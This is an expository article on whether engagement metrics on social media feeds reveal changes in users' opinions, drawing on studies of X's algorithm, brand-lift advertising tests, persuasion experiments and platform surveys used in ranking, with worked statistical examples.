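Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided the problem of strangers' posts by studying only posts from accounts that people followed. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, matching the national mix of ethnicity, gender and party. They asked participants how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others, rather than asking about each post. The values come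 from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

A language model then judged which of these values each post expressed. *Whose Values?* (2025), which describes the method, reports that people disagree about the values in a post, so the model was trained to predict how a particular reader would interpret it. For example, one reader might see a post demanding stricter border controls as expressing security, while another might see it as expressing domination.

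Next, the researchers estimated how strongly each value in a post raised or lowered its chance of promotion from the followed accounts into the "For you" feed. They compared the result with each person's own priorities by a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and around 0 when they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

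Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. Suppose someone ranks five values in the order caring, tolerance, tradition, security, power, and the feed promotes them in the order security, tradition, power, tolerance, caring. The differences are 4, 2, 1, 3 and 2, their squares add up to 34, and ρ is 1 − (6 × 34) ÷ 120, or −0.7.

The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The posts X promoted from those accounts did not, with an average correlation of −0.15. The algorithm favoured posts that expressed security, tradition and conformity to rules over posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone.

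| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts X promoted (second study) | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The mismatch was clear for Democrats in both studies. For Republicans it was close to zero and changed sign between the studies, so the evidence doesn't show that X promotes posts contrary to the values of all its users. When the researchers asked participants which values they thought the algorithm promoted, Democrats described a feed further from their own values than Republicans did, but both groups overestimated how well the feed matched their values.

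The party gap does not necessarily mean that X learned different things about Democrats and Republicans. Epstein and colleagues describe one promotion estimate for each of the 19 values. If they compared every user's values with those same estimates, an algorithm that promoted tradition equally to all users would still produce a gap, as long as Republicans care more about tradition.

### Do angry replies explain the mismatch?

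People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, so an algorithm that learned from those actions should have promoted such posts. Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain why it did not. Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. If those replies lead X to show them more such posts, they will have more to argue with, and their new replies will bring still more.

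Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions, but in the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If the predictions matched how often people take each action, and every other action had the same weight as a like, replies would contribute about two thirds of the total points at that 27-fold weight (6.8 × 27, or about 184, compared with 93 from all other actions). Even with the tenfold weight reported for August 2026, they would contribute 42%.

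Replies could therefore plausibly influence a feed even though they are rare. It is much less certain that they did, because the researchers had only 961 usable actions by 149 people, recorded over 24 hours. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were about 65, too few to compare the two parties reliably. The study also never changed anyone's replies to see whether their feed changed, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

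The party gap has other possible explanations. The posts that got the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so an algorithm that promoted popular posts would suit Republicans better regardless of how individual Democrats behaved. Ziv Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may argue more with posts they dislike. Outside researchers could test whether replying changes what users see by asking a random half of a group to stop replying for a few weeks, then comparing the two halves' feeds.

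### Young adults as feed designers

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what people say with what they do in a smaller, more artificial setting. Americans aged 18 to 24 first had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among those posts according to how much they wanted similar ones in an ideal feed.

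Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources but did not engage with them more. Of the 38 eligible participants, 34 engaged with a low-quality post but gave that type of post one coin or none.

That share is less striking than it sounds because the test is lenient. If someone divides ten coins as evenly as possible among eight posts, six posts get one coin each. Someone who wanted every type about equally could therefore have a "gap" after a single like.

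Twenty people with a gap then took part in interviews. They designed a feed for an imagined user (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) rather than for themselves. They chose which of 15 real Facebook posts to show and in what order, and explained their choices. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook.

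For this comparison they used rank-biased overlap, which measures how similar two ordered lists are and gives the most weight to the top. For short lists, a simple version is

overlap = Σ (p^(d−1) × A_d) ÷ Σ p^(d−1)

A_d is the share of the first d posts that the two lists have in common, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink further down the lists. For lists of three posts with p = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the only difference between the lists is that the top two posts are swapped, the values of A are 0, 1 and 1, and the overlap is 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 0.43. If the bottom two are swapped instead, the values are 1, 0.5 and 1, and the overlap is 0.86.

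For these posts, the feeds that participants designed overlapped with the engagement ranking significantly less than randomly ordered feeds did (p = 0.01). The participants prioritized balance and accuracy, and put reliable sources near the top.

The result is limited evidence about individual behaviour. The engagement ranking used the reactions of Facebook users in general, not the participants' own, and Kim and colleagues had excluded the four people without a gap. Four of the 20 designers also produced something like an engagement-driven feed, two of them deliberately, because they imagined they worked for the platform.

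The young designers mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, whereas users in the Twitter audit, who answered for themselves, mostly removed posts from their political opponents. The difference may arise because the designers were choosing for someone else, and people want less balance in their own feeds than they would recommend to others.

People who engage with posts they say they do not want may still prefer those posts. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, since people may describe what they wish they liked. A person who asks for science but watches gossip may enjoy the gossip. Kim and colleagues concede that people's true preferences may be impossible to establish, but argue that answers given after reflection come closer to them than quick reactions do.

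### One action, opposite meanings

Replies are the clearest example of an action that can mean either approval or disapproval. The marketing researchers Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz showed paid political posts on Facebook to more than half a million Americans. People were more likely to engage with posts for a cause they opposed than with posts for one they supported, according to ERIM's *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content*, the abstract of a talk on the work. Conservatives, for instance, engaged more with posts in favour of gun control. Mochon said in PsyPost's *the confrontation effect revealed* that the difference was fourfold in some cases.

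Downvotes make the two meanings easier to separate. Oswald and Bright (2021), in *How do climate change skeptics engage with opposing views?*, analysed more than 50,000 posts in a forum of climate sceptics. Posts that contradicted the sceptics' views attracted more comments than posts that agreed with them, but received lower vote scores. An analyst who counted only comments could have concluded that the forum was becoming more accepting of climate science. On a platform without a downvote button, much of that disapproval would appear only as comments.

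Viewing is ambiguous for a different reason, which is that people also read things out of curiosity. For *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) built an imitation of X and gave British and American participants two minutes to scroll through political posts cut off after about 100 characters. Participants could press "Read more", "Like" or "Share". For each standard deviation further to the right a participant was, the odds of opening a right-wing post relative to a left-wing one rose by only about 8%, while the equivalent odds for liking or sharing almost doubled.

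Likes and shares therefore indicated political leaning far better than reading did. What someone reads could easily change without their opinions changing, and people who read both sides may look one-sided to anyone who counts only their likes. But the site had no reply button, so participants could not publicly object to a post, which probably made engagement look more like approval than it does on X. Opening a post also required a click, which lingering on one does not, and Barrie and colleagues note that some clicks may reflect curiosity about the author.

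People can even spend longer viewing an organisation's post while supporting the organisation less. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), opposing comments under an organisation's post increased attention but made people less willing to donate to the organisation.

Likes usually express approval, but not always of the post's message. Someone who opposes a political cause may still like a friend's photograph from a rally for it out of loyalty, while a supporter may not like it because colleagues would see. Kim and colleagues found that friendship influenced their interview participants, who gave more prominence to posts labelled as liked or shared by the imagined user's friends. One participant recalled liking a conspiracy theory post and then receiving a flood of similar posts they did not want.

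### Reactions to posts and changes of opinion

These studies compared engagement, or a ranking based on it, with judgements made at about the same time. The comparisons help explain why an engagement count can mislead. But none of the studies measured people's opinions before and after a period of using a feed, so they cannot show that a feed changed anyone's mind.

The Twitter audit came closest by asking whether each tweet made people feel better or worse about the other side. Their answers were their own estimates of a change, given straight after reading, and the feeling may be gone an hour later. Annoyance at single posts does not reliably lead to a lower opinion of a party. The researchers who switched X's algorithm on and off found no significant difference in feelings about the other side after seven weeks, although the experiment that moved hostile posts on X found one after ten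 days.

Because each action is ambiguous, changes in engagement are also hard to interpret. Suppose two Democrats become friendlier towards Republicans over a month. One used to answer 4% of Republican posts with insults and now answers 2%, because the posts provoke less anger. The other used to ignore Republican posts and now answers 2% with polite questions. Their reply rates moved in opposite directions even though both became friendlier. Reading the replies would resolve this case, but likes and watch time contain no text to read.

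## How advertisers test whether a message changed minds

Advertisers face a simpler version of the measurement problem that feed researchers have. A company that pays to show a video wants to know whether viewers now think better of its product, but clicks are the easiest thing to count. Because the company is testing one message and not a whole feed, the platform can show the message to some people, withhold it from others, and ask both groups the same question. Google and Meta both offer advertisers this service under the name Brand Lift.

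### How a brand-lift study works

Google's *About Brand Lift* recommends Brand Lift for measuring goals such as brand awareness, "rather than traditional metrics such as clicks, impressions, or views".

1. The platform randomly divides the ad's audience in two. In Meta's *Lift Study*, a guide for studies that count purchases, the example allows 90% of accounts to receive the ad and withholds it from the other 10%.
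2. The campaign runs. Each time a space for an ad comes up, advertisers' bids compete for it in an automatic auction. When the tested ad wins the auction for someone in the control group, Meta holds it back.
3. The platform surveys both groups. Google puts its question on YouTube before a video starts. One of the examples in Google's *Set up Brand Lift* asks which of several oil brands the viewer has a positive opinion of. The list contains the advertiser's brand and up to three competitors.
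4. The platform subtracts the control group's share of favourable answers from the exposed group's share.

The auction step matters because ad systems choose who sees an ad. If a system shows a running-shoe ad mostly to runners, comparing people who saw it with everyone else would make the ad look persuasive even if it changed nobody's mind. Surveying only people for whom the ad won an auction mostly solves this problem.

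On Meta, the two groups still differ slightly. The supplement to *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) explains that people in the exposed group must have seen the ad before they can receive the survey, but people in the control group need not have scrolled to where the ad would have appeared. The exposed group may therefore contain slightly more heavy users.

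Suppose a charity spends $60,000 on a video that reaches a million people. The platform gets 2,500 answers from each group. In the control group, 500 people (20%) say they have a positive opinion of the charity, and in the exposed group 575 (23%) do. Google would describe the result in several ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute lift | 23% − 20% | 3 points |
| Relative lift | 3 ÷ 20 | 15% |
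| Headroom lift | 3 ÷ (100 − 20) | 3.75% |
| Lifted users | 3% × 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost per lifted user | $60,000 ÷ 30,000 | $2 |

The standard error of the absolute lift is √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 2,500 + 0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 2,500), or about 1.2 points. Google reports 80% intervals, which here would run from 1.5 to 4.5 points. The 95% interval that most researchers use would run from 0.7 to 5.3 points.

Google describes cost per lifted user as the cost to "change someone's mind", but the 30,000 is the number left after subtracting anyone the video put off. The method also doesn't show who changed their mind, because each person answers only after the campaign.

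Google's reports also don't distinguish an ad that turned people against the advertiser from one that had no effect, which would be a serious limitation in a study of harm. When a study has collected all its answers, Google reports a lift if it is positive and statistically significant, and otherwise reports "No lift detected".

### Small effects need very many answers

Public health bodies used Meta's service heavily during the pandemic. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) pooled 819 experiments from the service, in which 174 organisations tested COVID-19 vaccine ads on Facebook and Instagram. One of the paper's four authors worked at Meta. The sample includes nearly every relevant experiment from December 2020 to November 2021, so it avoids the usual bias from researchers publishing only their successes.

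On average, the ads raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. With 1.5 million answers, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The largest effect, 1.23 points, was on whether people felt they knew how to get vaccinated. Willingness to be vaccinated did not change significantly.

Few of the organisations could have learned this from their own results. Meta limits the number of answers per study, presumably to avoid annoying users, and the average experiment had 1,861 answers. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only changes of about 6 points or more, which is more than ten times the average effect. Only 99 of the 819 experiments were significant at the 10% level, and about 82 would have been significant by chance if no ad had worked. Athey and colleagues report that Meta began to grant more exceptions to the limit after seeing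 an early draft of their paper.

The campaigns cost about $3.41 per additional favourable survey answer. Athey and colleagues estimated the cost per vaccination at $5.68 by dividing this by 0.6, the correlation between survey answers and vaccination rates across American counties. The survey answers are a proxy for vaccination, and a correlation across counties does not show that an ad which changes answers also leads people to get vaccinated. Athey and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not test it.

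### Clicks and likes compared with measured persuasion

Advertisers who have click counts and measured lift for many campaigns can check whether the two rise together. The industry gives its advice with more confidence than the evidence supports, and much of that evidence comes from companies that sell the surveys.

The largest and oldest comparison is *Beyond Clicks and Impressions* (2011), by the market research company Nielsen. It drew on a database of more than 500 online campaigns and compared their click-through rates (the share of ad views that led to a click) with changes in five survey measures. Click-through rates had a weak positive correlation with people's memory of the ad and virtually none with awareness of the brand, opinion of it or intention to buy. Nielsen charts these correlations without giving the coefficients. Its control groups matched the exposed groups demographically,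 but Nielsen did not assign people to the groups at random.

In *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think*, Coffman describes a test of political videos by the nonprofit Harmony Labs and Swayable, a company that sells persuasion tests. They promoted 18 progressive videos on Facebook and recorded clicks, likes, shares and time spent. Swayable separately showed 10,000 people either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then asked whether they agreed with the progressive video's points. It found no correlation between a video's engagement and how much it changed opinions. One of the most engaging videos showed crying children being separated from parents who lacked immigration papers. It made the most conservative viewers less supportive of DACA, a programme that protects people brought to the United States illegally as children. A far less engaging video, full of jokes and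 emojis, made them more supportive.

A finding of no correlation is weaker evidence than it looks when the lifts are so noisy. Random error in one of two measures shrinks the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(V ÷ (V + E))

Error in measuring campaigns' effects makes the correlation between clicks and persuasion look weaker than it is. An experiment with 1,861 answers, the average in Athey and colleagues' sample, has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the true effects vary between campaigns with a standard deviation of 1 point, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.2.

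Swayable's data were probably noisier. If it divided its 10,000 people evenly among the 18 videos and then into two groups, each group had about 280 people. The standard error of the difference between the two groups on a yes-or-no question would then be about 4 percentage points, and larger once Swayable split the results by audience. One of the people involved called the resulting chart "random static", but it could look that way even if engaging videos did tend to persuade.

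A more recent test, Grow Progress' *Engagement Isn't Persuasion*, avoids part of this problem by using larger groups, but covers only four ads. Two climate organisations gave Grow Progress, which also sells persuasion tests, the clean-energy ads with the highest engagement in a database. For each ad, about 1,200 people saw either the ad or unrelated content. The most promising ad had the message that the sun doesn't send bills. The other three ranged from no measurable effect to a backlash, which was strongest for an ad that blamed Republican lawmakers for rising costs.

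High engagement did not guarantee persuasion. But Grow Progress tested no ads with low engagement, so the results cannot show whether engaging ads persuade more or less than others on average. The company also notes that most of the ads were not designed to persuade and that it did not test them on their original audiences.

Independent evidence on commercial brands is more favourable to behavioural measures. *Enduring Attitudes and Contextual Interest* (2020) followed 32 brands in 14 product categories over time. Survey answers and online actions were only weakly correlated, but each helped predict later values of the other. Adding surveys to behavioural data greatly improved sales forecasts for products that people buy without much thought, but did little for products they consider carefully. Online behaviour can therefore predict sales well and still be a poor substitute for asking people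 what they think of a brand.

### Four popular clips about a Chinese law

*Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (Fisman, Li and Miao, 2025) tested whether popular political videos affected the comments people sent to China's parliament. In September 2023, the parliament invited comments on a proposal to punish acts "harming national sentiments", such as wearing offensive clothing. During the comment period, the researchers recruited 2,122 people through a Chinese survey company and randomly assigned them to watch a one-minute Douyin clip in favour of the law, a clip against it, one of each, or nothing. Participants could then write a comment, which the researchers submitted anonymously to the official website.

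Three assistants classified the comments as supportive, opposing or neutral, and disagreed about only 16 people's responses. In the group that watched nothing, 11.4% wrote an opposing comment and 5.6% a supportive one. The table shows how each clip changed those shares, in percentage points. The 95% intervals are calculated from the t-statistics in Fisman, Li and Miao's (2026) slides with the same title.

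| Clip | Opposing comments | Supportive comments |
|---|---|---|
| For the law, emotional | −7.1 (−11.3 to −2.9) | +8.1 |
| For the law, calm | −2.3 (−7.0 to 2.4) | −0.5 |
| Against the law, emotional | +2.0 (−3.2 to 7.2) | −0.6 |
| Against the law, calm | +11.4 (5.5 to 17.3) | −0.2 |

The calm critical clip doubled the share of people who objected, while two of the other clips had no detectable effect. People who watched one clip from each side commented roughly as often as those who watched no clip.

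According to the slides, every clip had at least 300,000 likes. If so, an observer could not have told from a very high like count whether a clip would change people's opinions, or in which direction. But other figures in the slides are hard to reconcile with that threshold. The slides estimate views by assuming that 5% of views lead to a like, and they give a total of 936,000 Douyin views for the calm critical videos among the month's top 50. That implies about 47,000 likes for all of those videos together. The 2025 paper states the threshold only for the clips that supported the law, so the four clips may have differed a lot in popularity.

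Even with reliable counts, four clips could not establish a general correlation between likes and persuasion. The researchers deliberately chose popular clips, so they had no unpopular ones for comparison. The clips also differed in their arguments, speakers and tone, any of which could explain the differences in effect. According to Li and Miao's *Short Video and Public Attitude* (2025), Fisman and colleagues registered the study in January 2025, more than a year after collecting the main data, so the registration cannot show which comparisons they had planned.

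People may refrain from commenting for reasons other than agreement. Clips in favour of the law raised participants' own tendency to see critics as unpatriotic by 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, but their estimate of other people's intolerance by 1.1 points. Some participants may have become less willing to object while disliking the law as much as before.

To test this, Fisman and colleagues showed 536 new people one of the two supportive clips and then told them that earlier participants had been fairly tolerant of critics. In the main experiment, the emotional clip had produced 4.6 points fewer opposing comments than the calm one. In the new group, the difference was 1.2 points and not significant. The interval for the new group runs from about −8 to +6 points, which includes the original 4.6-point reduction, so the result does not establish their claim that the information erased the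 effect. Their evidence is better for supportive comments, where the difference between the two experiments was significant.

The effects did not seem to last. When the researchers followed up with 173 participants after six months and 160 after a year, most had forgotten the videos, and the groups no longer differed detectably in their stated willingness to comment. Samples this small could have missed a modest lasting effect. But even a brief effect was enough to matter because the law had a 30-day comment period.

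### The same rise in use, opposite shifts in opinion

People usually see political messages repeatedly and from familiar faces, which a one-minute clip in a survey cannot reproduce. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid people to follow particular creators for five months. Their 4,716 participants were Americans aged 18 to 45 who used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. The researchers recommended five creators to each person in the main treatment groups. Depending on the group, these were progressive creators who mostly discussed politics, progressive creators who seldom did, or creators who avoided politics almost entirely. Some participants could earn $20 every two weeks by answering quiz questions about the creators' videos.

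The quizzes worked, and people who received them spent about 10% more time on social media than the control group. Around the November election, those who followed either kind of progressive creator held more liberal policy views, while those who followed non-political creators had become more conservative. The treatment and non-political groups differed by about 0.1 standard deviations. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the non-political creators led people to spend more time on platforms where right-leaning content was doing well that autumn. The 10% rise in use would not have been enough to tell which participants had moved left.

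An observer who counted political videos would also have misjudged how much opinions changed. The mostly apolitical creators shifted policy views about as much as the political ones did, with far fewer political videos. Participants also rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy. Dividing the similar total effects by the number of political videos suggests that each of these creators' political videos had a larger effect, but the researchers did not test this by varying the number of political videos while keeping the creators the same.

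### What a platform could reuse to test its feed

Platforms already measure changes in opinion for advertisers. To apply the same method to a feed, a platform would randomly assign people to two rankings, ask both groups the same question about a party or a public issue, and compare their average answers. This would differ from platforms' existing surveys about whether people find their feed worthwhile.

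A platform can collect enough survey answers to detect small changes in opinion. As a rule of thumb, a test needs 16 ÷ d² people per group, where d is the effect in standard deviations (SD). Detecting the 0.027 SD fall in polarization from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would therefore take about 22,000 people in each group. Meta collected more than 30 times that total in survey answers for the vaccine campaigns. Those campaigns had an average effect of about 0.011 SD, so pooled surveys can detect effects smaller than the ones researchers have found for feeds.

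The advertising service would need some changes to test a feed for harm. Google does not let advertisers use its surveys to collect information on sensitive topics such as political affiliation, religion or health. Meta seems less restrictive, since *Government and nonprofits*, a copy of a Meta guide, invites political organisations to use Brand Lift. The test would also have to report opinion changes in either direction, and repeat its questions over months, because people use a feed for much longer than an ad campaign runs.

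These changes would not solve the problem Clementson raises, that a ranking can also change what people post and so affect both groups. Randomly assigning whole regions or communities would capture more of that effect, but the platform would have far fewer units to compare, so it would need a longer trial or a larger effect to detect a difference.

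## What platforms ask users beyond engagement

Besides selling brand-lift studies to advertisers, many platforms survey users about the posts in their feeds and use the answers in ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already doing so. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, calls the practice "far from pervasive" in a commentary. Both can be true, because the workshop was for major platforms interested in the subject. If any of these surveys revealed changes in opinion, platforms would already have the evidence that likes and watch time don't provide.

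### How an answer becomes part of the ranking

A platform can ask only a few of its users about a few of its posts. It therefore trains a model on the answers it gets, and the model estimates how any user would answer about any post. Eckles (2021), in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, told a US Senate subcommittee that such estimates can enter the ranking score in the same way as predicted likes and comments. The weighted sum then gains another term:

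score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(favourable answer)

Suppose the weights on likes, comments and favourable survey answers (w₁ to w₃) are 1, 5 and 0.6. An angry post has a 20% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a comment and a 30% chance of a favourable answer. For a helpful post, the chances are 15%, 2% and 70%. On engagement alone, the angry post scores 0.45 and the helpful post 0.25. Adding the survey term raises the scores to 0.63 and 0.67, so the helpful post ranks higher.

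Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for short videos. Each day, Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, which the engineers reduce to yes or no. A small model then learns to predict the answer, partly from the main ranking system's predictions of what the user will do.

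According to Meta, the model labels 71.5% of videos correctly, compared with 59.5% for the company's earlier rules for guessing people's interests. When the model predicts a good match, users agree 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% with the earlier rules. Together with the share of good matches that each method found, these figures imply that users considered about 39% of the videos a good match. Always guessing "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules.

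Predictions of people's answers about single posts are still rough. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation in them. Such predictions can improve a feed because the platform applies them to a great many posts.

Some platforms act only on the more confident predictions. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a fixed bonus to a video's score if the predicted chance of a favourable answer, p, is above 0.76. If p is below 0.38, the system subtracts β × (0.38 − p), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Videos in between keep their original score. If β is 0.5, a video with a predicted chance of 0.18 loses 0.1 points.

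### Worth your time, good for the world

Facebook and Instagram have asked users whether a post was worth their time. This is an easy standard to meet, and workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube asks viewers what they thought of a video, and has used the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". It has also trained a model to predict how people it did not ask would answer.

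Cunningham says answers to most such questions closely follow engagement, and people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Yet when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Both findings can hold because adding predicted survey answers to a ranking can reduce misinformation even if people rate it fairly well, as long as those answers favour such posts less than the engagement terms do.

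Facebook has also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. According to Cunningham, platforms often try several wordings and keep the one whose answers best match their own measures of harmful content. They are reluctant to be seen judging political posts, and a survey lets them justify demoting a post by pointing to what users want. A question chosen this way may help find bad posts, but it wasn't designed to measure what users believe.

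Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, uses surveys to measure quality. In *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys* (2025), Kapil, Giemza and colleagues describe asking users, "How visually pleasing or displeasing is this Pin?" They collected at least ten ratings for each of 5,000 images, 1,000 from each of five subjects, including art and home decor. They then trained a model to predict which of two images on the same subject had the higher average rating. The model had about 2.5 million pairs to learn from, but they all came from the same 5,000 averages.

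The team averaged the ratings to remove differences between individual users. Each image therefore has one score for all users, which cannot show how a particular person's taste or politics has changed.

Pinterest also treats some user settings as non-engagement signals. Social Media Today reports that users can choose which body types, hair patterns or skin tones Pinterest shows first. Facebook has a similar control for videos. Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) explains that choosing "Show More" or "Show Less" temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of a video and others like it. However, on most platforms only a few percent of people use such controls.

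### Effects on retention

Platforms judge a survey term partly by its effect on retention, or whether people keep coming back. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that demoting posts flagged by Facebook's "bad for the world" model reduced objectionable content but also reduced the number of times people opened Facebook. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left a greater number of objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but use no longer fell, and Facebook approved this version. Roddy Lindsay argued in an opinion piece for The Information that the company should risk a short-term loss to improve the feed.

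Short tests can be misleading about retention. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other people, but after two years they were less active.

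In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by users' survey answers about individual posts improves retention. Meta has since reported that its survey-trained ranking for Reels improved retention, but not by how much. In a test on more than 10 million users, the ranking also increased high ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ratings by 6.84% and raised total engagement by 5.2%.

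Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta asked people in 18 countries on a large, unnamed video platform one of three questions: whether a video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, or how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Each question received between 59,000 and 76,000 answers. The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day.

| Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
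|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour and background | 78.0% | 0.830 |
| The same, plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 |
| The same, plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 0.838 |
| The same, plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 0.860 |

Only the question about returning significantly improved the predictions, as the principle of compatibility would suggest.

When Bakhshi and colleagues included predicted answers to the "likely to return" question in the ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030 (±0.026). They describe their results as both percentages and percentage points, but sessions are a count, so this is most likely a rise of 0.03%, or three extra sessions for every 10,000. They warn that a two-week test does not establish any longer-term value to users.

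### Could these questions reveal a change of opinion?

Most of the questions are about a post, or about the user's experience of the platform.

| Question | What the answer describes |
|---|---|
| Was this video worth your time? | One video |
| Is this post good or bad for the world? | One post |
| How visually pleasing is this Pin? | One image |
| Did you experience bullying in the past week? | An experience |
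| How satisfied are you with the platform? | The product |

Someone may find an attack on a politician worth their time because they agree with it, or because they want to know what the other side is saying. If the average answer rises after a ranking change, the most likely reason is that the ranking now picks videos people prefer, as the engineers intended. A rise in like rates is ambiguous in the same way. Predicted answers are even harder to interpret in Meta's system, because they depend partly on predicted engagement and so share some of the ambiguity of likes and watch time.

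Other surveys ask about the platform as a whole. Meta has regularly asked people whether they encountered problems such as bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. YouTube has asked viewers whether their home page had too many clickbait videos. The answers often shift when a platform changes its ranking, and they can reveal harassment that automatic classifiers miss. But they do not show whether anyone changed their opinion of a political party or an issue.

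Facebook came closer to measuring changes in opinion when it asked users whether posts helped them understand political issues. This measure rose 3.9% when the company began to demote posts that people were likely to dismiss. But a user who says a post about immigration was helpful may have moved left, moved right, or learned something without changing their opinion.

Platforms have sometimes measured broader outcomes, such as well-being and polarization. Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes usually shift these by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. The public evidence they cite on polarization comes from the experiments Meta ran with academics in 2020.

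At least one ordinary platform test seems to have detected a change in political opinion. Before the 2012 presidential election, Facebook randomly assigned more than a million Americans to a ranking that gave hard news more prominence. Eckles reports that a preliminary analysis found these users had more political knowledge, different policy preferences and higher turnout, although the new ranking affected only a small fraction of posts. The test could detect these differences because the analysts looked at political outcomes and compared randomly assigned groups.

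In *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, Stray and Hadfield (2023) later announced an experiment with Meta employees that would adjust volunteers' Facebook feeds over several months in response to their feedback. A retitled copy of the article, *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*, gives the aim as showing that any survey measure could steer recommendations towards a chosen long-term outcome. In principle, that outcome could be political opinion. The team does not appear to have published results, and Stray's later Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a browser extension instead.

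### The cost of asking about opinion

The rule of thumb of 16 ÷ d² people per group is a rounded version of the standard formula:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of d SD. Detecting the 0.027 SD fall in polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would therefore take about 21,500 people per group, or 43,000 in total.

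Asking the same people beforehand reduces the required sample size because their earlier answers explain much of the variation in their later ones. If the correlation between the two sets of answers is r, the platform can multiply the sample size by 1 − r². With r = 0.9, the factor is 0.19, and about 4,100 people per group are enough.

A correlation of 0.9 is optimistic, especially for a single question. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources had about 11,700 people per group and could detect a change of 0.019 SD in polarization among its participants. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. At that correlation, detecting a change of 0.027 SD would take about 6,000 people per group, and at 0.7 it would take 11,000.

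The platform also has to persuade people to answer twice. Suppose 2% of users answer a question in their feed, and half of those answer again two months later. With r = 0.9, the platform would have to ask about 820,000 people to get 8,200 complete pairs. Without the earlier answers, it would have to ask about 2.15 million. The advantage disappears if fewer than 19% of first-time respondents answer again.

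These numbers are small for a large platform. Meta's Reels test had more than 10 million users, and 43,000 is about 0.4% of that. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes a 2018 test on 0.05% of Facebook's users, about a million people at the time. In the same year, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about whether a ranking change had affected their well-being, and found no difference. If half of them had the new ranking, the survey could have detected an effect of about 0.018 SD. Facebook has therefore already collected more than enough answers for one test of this kind, though on a different question.

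Platforms also measure much smaller effects on behaviour. Bakhshi and colleagues report a 0.03% rise in session counts. If the SD of people's session counts is about equal to the average, that rise is 0.0003 SD, or about a ninetieth of the fall in polarization.

The harder limit is how many questions users will tolerate. A platform that tested 100 ranking changes a year, with 43,000 answers each, would need 4.3 million answers about politics. It could instead use its holdout groups, which are random sets of users who do not receive new features, typically for 6 to 12 months. Surveying a holdout group and other users once or twice a year would measure the combined effect of all the changes. The surveys would not show which change was responsible, but the platform could run a separate test if it found an effect.

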